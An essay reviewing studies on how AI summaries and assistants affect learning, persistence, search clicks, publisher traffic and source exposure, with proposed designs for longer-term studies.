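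Uniform advice is weaker evidence of shallow knowledge, because people who all read the same summary will tend to write similar things even if they understand it perfectly. People who see a set of links can open different pages or spend longer on different parts, so their advice will vary more, even if the pages contain the same facts. Variety may be useful to a friend who asks several people for advice, but it doesn't show how much each person has learned.

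Participants' reports that they learned less from AI give Melumad and Yun's case more support. People are poor judges of their own learning, but the pupils in England erred in AI's favour, rating the chatbot as more helpful than the notes even though the notes helped them remember more. If Melumad and Yun's participants had shared that bias, they would have reported learning more from AI.

Less knowledge and less effort probably both contributed. People who spend less time reading usually pick up fewer details, so they have less to write about. They may also care less about a task that took little time. Researchers could separate the two by quizzing people on the facts and paying them for correct answers. If the gap in quiz scores then disappeared, effort would explain most of the difference in their advice.

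The other complication is research time, which one Slashdot commenter argued should have been the same for both groups because people learn more in four hours than in two. This is a good objection to any claim that AI summaries teach less per minute, but a weaker objection to a study of normal use, since many people choose summaries to spend less time.

Readers can use the time a summary saves to learn about something else. Suppose a full article takes ten minutes and leaves the reader with six lasting points, while a summary takes two minutes and leaves two. Half an hour of full articles would then leave 18 points about three subjects, and half an hour of summaries 30 points about 15 subjects. But a reader with two isolated points about a subject may be unable to explain or apply them. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants to keep up with the news or advise a friend.

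In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, an article for general readers, Melumad concludes that AI summaries were less educational than searching "in virtually all the ways that matter". The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. According to Slashdot, Google users retained more information in the experiment with identical facts, but none of the accounts mentions a test on a later day. The experiments are good evidence about how people use what they have just read, but they don't show how much people remember later.

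### When the AI help stops

Much of the research on AI and learning is about AI help in general, not summaries. Klopukh cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found ChatGPT had a strong positive effect on students' learning performance. Most research of this kind covers skills like programming and language learning, and some studies had only nine people in a group. Kreijkes and colleagues point out a more serious problem with another review, which included several studies that let people use AI during the test itself. High scores on such a test may reflect the AI's ability rather than the student's learning.

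Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this problem by taking the AI away before the test. Across three experiments, 1,222 participants worked on problems with or without an AI assistant, and then all worked without one. Two experiments used fraction problems. In the third, 201 people did reading comprehension problems, with GPT-5 as the assistant.

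People performed better while they had AI help. Once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it, in both arithmetic and reading. The reading experiment tested how well people handled further problems without help. It did not test what they remembered of a text they had read earlier, so it is indirect evidence about summaries. It supports the worry that someone used to AI help may struggle more, or stop sooner, when reading a difficult page alone.

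The fraction experiments show how large such effects can be. In the first, participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 problems. Liu and colleagues had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". On three final problems without AI, these participants solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The harm is probably smaller than those figures. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. These exclusions removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with GPT-5, who could get correct answers whether or not they understood fractions. The group working alone therefore lost more of its weakest members.

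The second fraction experiment fixed this by testing everyone's skill before the AI became available. The gap was smaller: people who had used AI help solved 71% of the final problems, and those who had worked without it solved 77% (d = 0.20). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who weren't given the AI, and the few who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern may not be causal. The groups did about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but these may have been too few to reveal differences in skill or motivation.

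The setting may also have encouraged people to give up. Participants lost the AI without warning, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. In the second fraction experiment, people without AI lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. Losing a tool that answers every question is more frustrating, so some people may have skipped problems out of annoyance. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the effect fades after a break or builds up with daily use.

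### Following ordinary readers for several months

To find out how summaries affect retention, researchers would need to follow people who read web pages for their own reasons. They could randomly assign volunteers to three groups for six months. The first group would have a summary button to use as they pleased. The second would read as they normally do, without the button. The third would also have no button but would only skim each page, in about the time it takes to read a summary. Comparing the skimmers with the people who mainly used summaries would show whether a minute or two is better spent reading a summary or skimming the original.

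A browser extension could record which pages people opened, how long they spent on them and whether they used a summary. Researchers would then ask about some pages after a week and others after a month. The questions should cover points that a typical summary includes, points it leaves out and problems that require the reader to apply an idea. Before answering, people would estimate their scores, which would show whether summaries make readers more overconfident. They should earn a little money for each correct answer, so that low effort isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

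The researchers should mainly compare the groups as they assigned them. People decide which pages to summarise, and they probably choose the ones they care about least, which they would remember less well even if they read them in full. They should also compare how much people remember per page and per hour, since a group that remembers less of each page may still learn more overall by covering more pages.

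The study would need about 400 people per group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups. If a quarter dropped out over the six months, it would have to start with about 530 per group, or 1,600 in all. At the end, everyone could read one long, unfamiliar article without a summary and stop whenever they liked. If the people in the group with the button stopped sooner or understood less, months of using summaries would have affected how they read without them.

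## What people go on to read

A summary can lead people to read the source or give them enough information that they don't. Most of the evidence about which is more common comes from search-result summaries and chatbot answers, because researchers can count how often people click through to the source. When people summarise a page they already have open, click counts can't show how much of it they go on to read.

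### Clicks in everyday browsing

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published an analysis of 900 adults' browsing records from that March. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the research.

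People clicked on the sources cited in an overview even less often, in about 1% of visits, though Pew counted only the first three sources. People ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. Pew treated a session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so some of these people may only have switched to another program.

These figures don't prove that overviews stop people from clicking. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and many questions need only a short answer. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce will probably leave once they see the number, whether it comes from an AI summary or an ordinary result.

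The gaps remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for differences between users and in the length and form of their queries. But the form of a query is a poor guide to what will satisfy the person asking. "How many grams are in an ounce" and "how do heat pumps work in winter" both start with "how", but only the first has a one-line answer. The researchers therefore make no claim about cause.

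### An experiment that hid the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly chose who would see overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

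Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches in the first two groups, three times the rate in Xu and colleagues' audit of trending queries. Overviews are probably much more common in everyday searches than in trending ones, so the earlier estimate of about 7 million wrong answers an hour, which used the audit's rate, may be too low.

| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
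| Clicks per search, where Google had an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click, where Google had an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, where Google had no overview | 50% | 47% |

When overviews appeared, they cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. That count excludes advertisements but includes links inside the overviews, so those links did not make up for the lost visits. Where Google had no overview, the small differences between the groups could be due to chance, which suggests that the extension changed little else. The two groups also searched about equally often. Across all searches, clicks fell by about 19%.

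The table also helps separate the effect of overviews from that of the type of question, which Pew's records did not do. Among people who saw overviews, searches that produced one led to 0.25 fewer clicks than other searches. Among people whose overviews were hidden, the same kinds of search led to only 0.05 fewer. In this experiment, the type of question therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gap and the overviews for the rest. Pew's data are older and come from different people, but overviews probably caused much of the gap there too.

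Nearly all the effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. In those searches, hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding an overview lower on the page made no difference. Moving overviews down the page might therefore preserve more visits to websites. But Google chooses the position, and may put overviews lower for searches in which people want a website anyway.

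Agarwal and Sen later raised their estimate of the fall in clicks slightly, to 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that they swapped the groups after the first two weeks. People who started seeing overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. Clicks fell mainly in searches for information. There was no measurable change in searches for a particular website or for something to buy, though there were fewer of these searches.

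People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. But many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy to rely on AI, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages. They estimate that overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. They also discuss research that found more activity on the discussion site Reddit, perhaps because overviews often cite it even though it seldom ranks near the top of search results. So a summary can send more readers to some sites while reducing visits overall.

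### Which visits disappear

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has said that AI overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly returns to the results. If she is right, people could click less without missing much worthwhile reading.

Agarwal and Sen's updated analysis gives this explanation little support. With overviews on or off, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and people returned to the results page after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab. The time people spent on websites did not differ measurably between the two groups.

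If overviews had mainly removed poor visits, the group without overviews would have had more such visits. Overviews would have prevented roughly 40% of that group's clicks. If 36% of these extra visits had ended within ten seconds, for example, about 25% of all the group's visits would have ended that quickly. The analysis can't rule out a smaller difference, and time on a website doesn't show how carefully someone read it.

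People rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with or without overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. This describes the ratings fairly, but they may miss a real convenience. Overviews saved each person about one click every two days, which is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of Google, and more than 95% of people said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The published results don't show how much time the overviews saved.

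### The 4% who click through from chatbots

In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to original news sources. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mistakenly presented this as 4% of chatbot users, which would mean that hardly any of them regularly visit a source.

The 4% is a share of everyone in the survey. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, and that 42% of those users say they always or often click through. The two figures agree, since 42% of 9% is just under 4%.

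| Where people get news | Always or often click through, all respondents | Always or often click through, users only |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

Chatbot users say they click through about as often as people who use search engines for news. The figure for chatbot users ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. But the Reuters Institute classes 38% of people who use chatbots for news as "news lovers", its most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents. News lovers would probably open more news stories than other people whatever tool they used.

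The 4% and the 42% also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone may say they "often" check sources because they think they should, or because they remember the few times they did. "Often" has no fixed meaning, so the 42% can't be compared with Pew's 8%, which is a share of recorded visits.

People most often clicked through to get more detail, but chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%), perhaps because the chatbot's answer had already told them enough. If so, people who doubt the answer would make up a larger share of those who still click, which fits chatbot users' greater interest in checking the news.

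### Which sources readers see

A summary also changes which sources readers come across. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

The cited sites were more credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and the public, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page. One reason is that about half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14% of the cited links.

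Most people don't give every result on the page equal attention, though. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the top three results gained the most clicks when the overview above them was removed. Xu and colleagues found that the first three results averaged 0.75, slightly above the 0.74 for the overviews' sources, and that the top result alone averaged 0.78. For someone who usually opens one of the first few links, an overview therefore doesn't improve source quality.

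These averages leave out many sites because the ratings covered only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page links. Google's overviews draw on a wider range of sites than its ordinary results. The 100 most common sites supplied 57% of the cited links, compared with 72% of the first-page links.

Readers may not notice this variety. In spring 2025, Google showed at most three of an overview's sources on a desktop screen until the user asked for more, and a phone might show none. People rarely click even the visible sources, so most read a summary that combines these sources without visiting any of them.

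### What publishers lose

At least 50.6% of the pages cited in the audit carried display advertising, which earns money only when someone visits. The true share is probably higher, because Xu and colleagues did not check social media and video sites for advertisements. The rate was 60% for sports pages and 28% for health pages, but many health sites depend on subscriptions or sales, which also require visitors.

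The audit didn't measure lost income, and a site that ranks first for a search can lose clicks to an overview that never mentions it. Agarwal and Sen therefore argue in the online publication ProMarket that letting publishers withdraw their pages from overviews would not solve the problem. The overview would still appear, using other sources, and people would still click less.

Organic search traffic from Google to more than 2,500 websites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. Overviews can't account for all of this, partly because Google mostly leaves them out of searches for breaking news, but the experiment makes it likely that they contributed. Readers could be affected too, because overviews depend on people writing the pages they summarise, and Xu and colleagues warn that lost income could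 leave overviews with poorer material.

### Summaries for choosing what to read

People use academic search to find documents, so a summary fails if it ends their search. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested summaries meant to help people decide which documents to read, which is how some students already use them. The team added a short AI summary above the results in a social science search engine. It covered the top five results, with a numbered link to each, and users saw about half of it unless they expanded it.

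Thirty social scientists and students each did two searches of up to ten minutes, one with the summary and one without. They had to bookmark publications or datasets worth returning to.

| Average per search | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results opened | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Results bookmarked | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Searches reworded | 4.73 | 4.27 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the small improvements in workload, satisfaction and confidence. Participants did report less mental demand with the summary, but this was one of six workload measures, so it could easily be a chance result. Half of the participants preferred the version with the summary, eight preferred the one without it and seven had no preference.

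Opening fewer results could mean that the summary helped people rule out irrelevant ones, or that it led them to overlook good ones. Schott and colleagues' results can't settle which, because they don't show how useful the bookmarked items were. One participant appreciated having a starting point but said the summary "didn't decrease my job at all". Several participants thought the summaries were more useful for unfamiliar topics.

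The summaries also contained mistakes that matter when people are choosing what to read. The researchers checked GPT-4o mini's summaries for ten sample queries and judged five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. Two of the ten left out at least one of the five results, although the instructions required the model to mention them all. The model is old, and a newer one would probably do better. In this design, the full list also remains below the summary, so users can scroll down to find a missing result.

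### Where the saved time goes

People could use the time a summary saves to open more sources, to read a few more deeply or to do something else. In Agarwal and Sen's study, people who saw overviews did not search more often or stay measurably longer on the websites they opened. This is an early sign that they read less through search, but they may have read more elsewhere, for example by going straight to a favourite news site.

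Total browsing time would be a poor test of this. Before the experiment, participants visited about 200 different websites in 20 days, while overviews reduced each person's clicks by only seven or eight in two weeks. A change that small would be hard to detect among everything else people do online.

A better test would follow what each person reads in the hour after a search. Researchers could hide the overview for a random half of each person's searches, then compare that person's reading with and without it. They would record which pages on the same subject the person opens, how far they scroll and how long they stay. If overviews lead people to more sources, people will open more of these pages after seeing an overview. If overviews lead to deeper reading, people will open about as many pages but spend longer on each and scroll further. If both the number of pages and the total time fall,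 people are reading less about the subject.

The same method would work for page summaries. The browser could offer its summary button on a random half of long articles, and researchers could check whether readers scroll past the opening, follow the article's links or close it. They would need to track phones as well as computers, because otherwise someone who reads a summary on their computer and the full article later on their phone would seem to have stopped at the summary.
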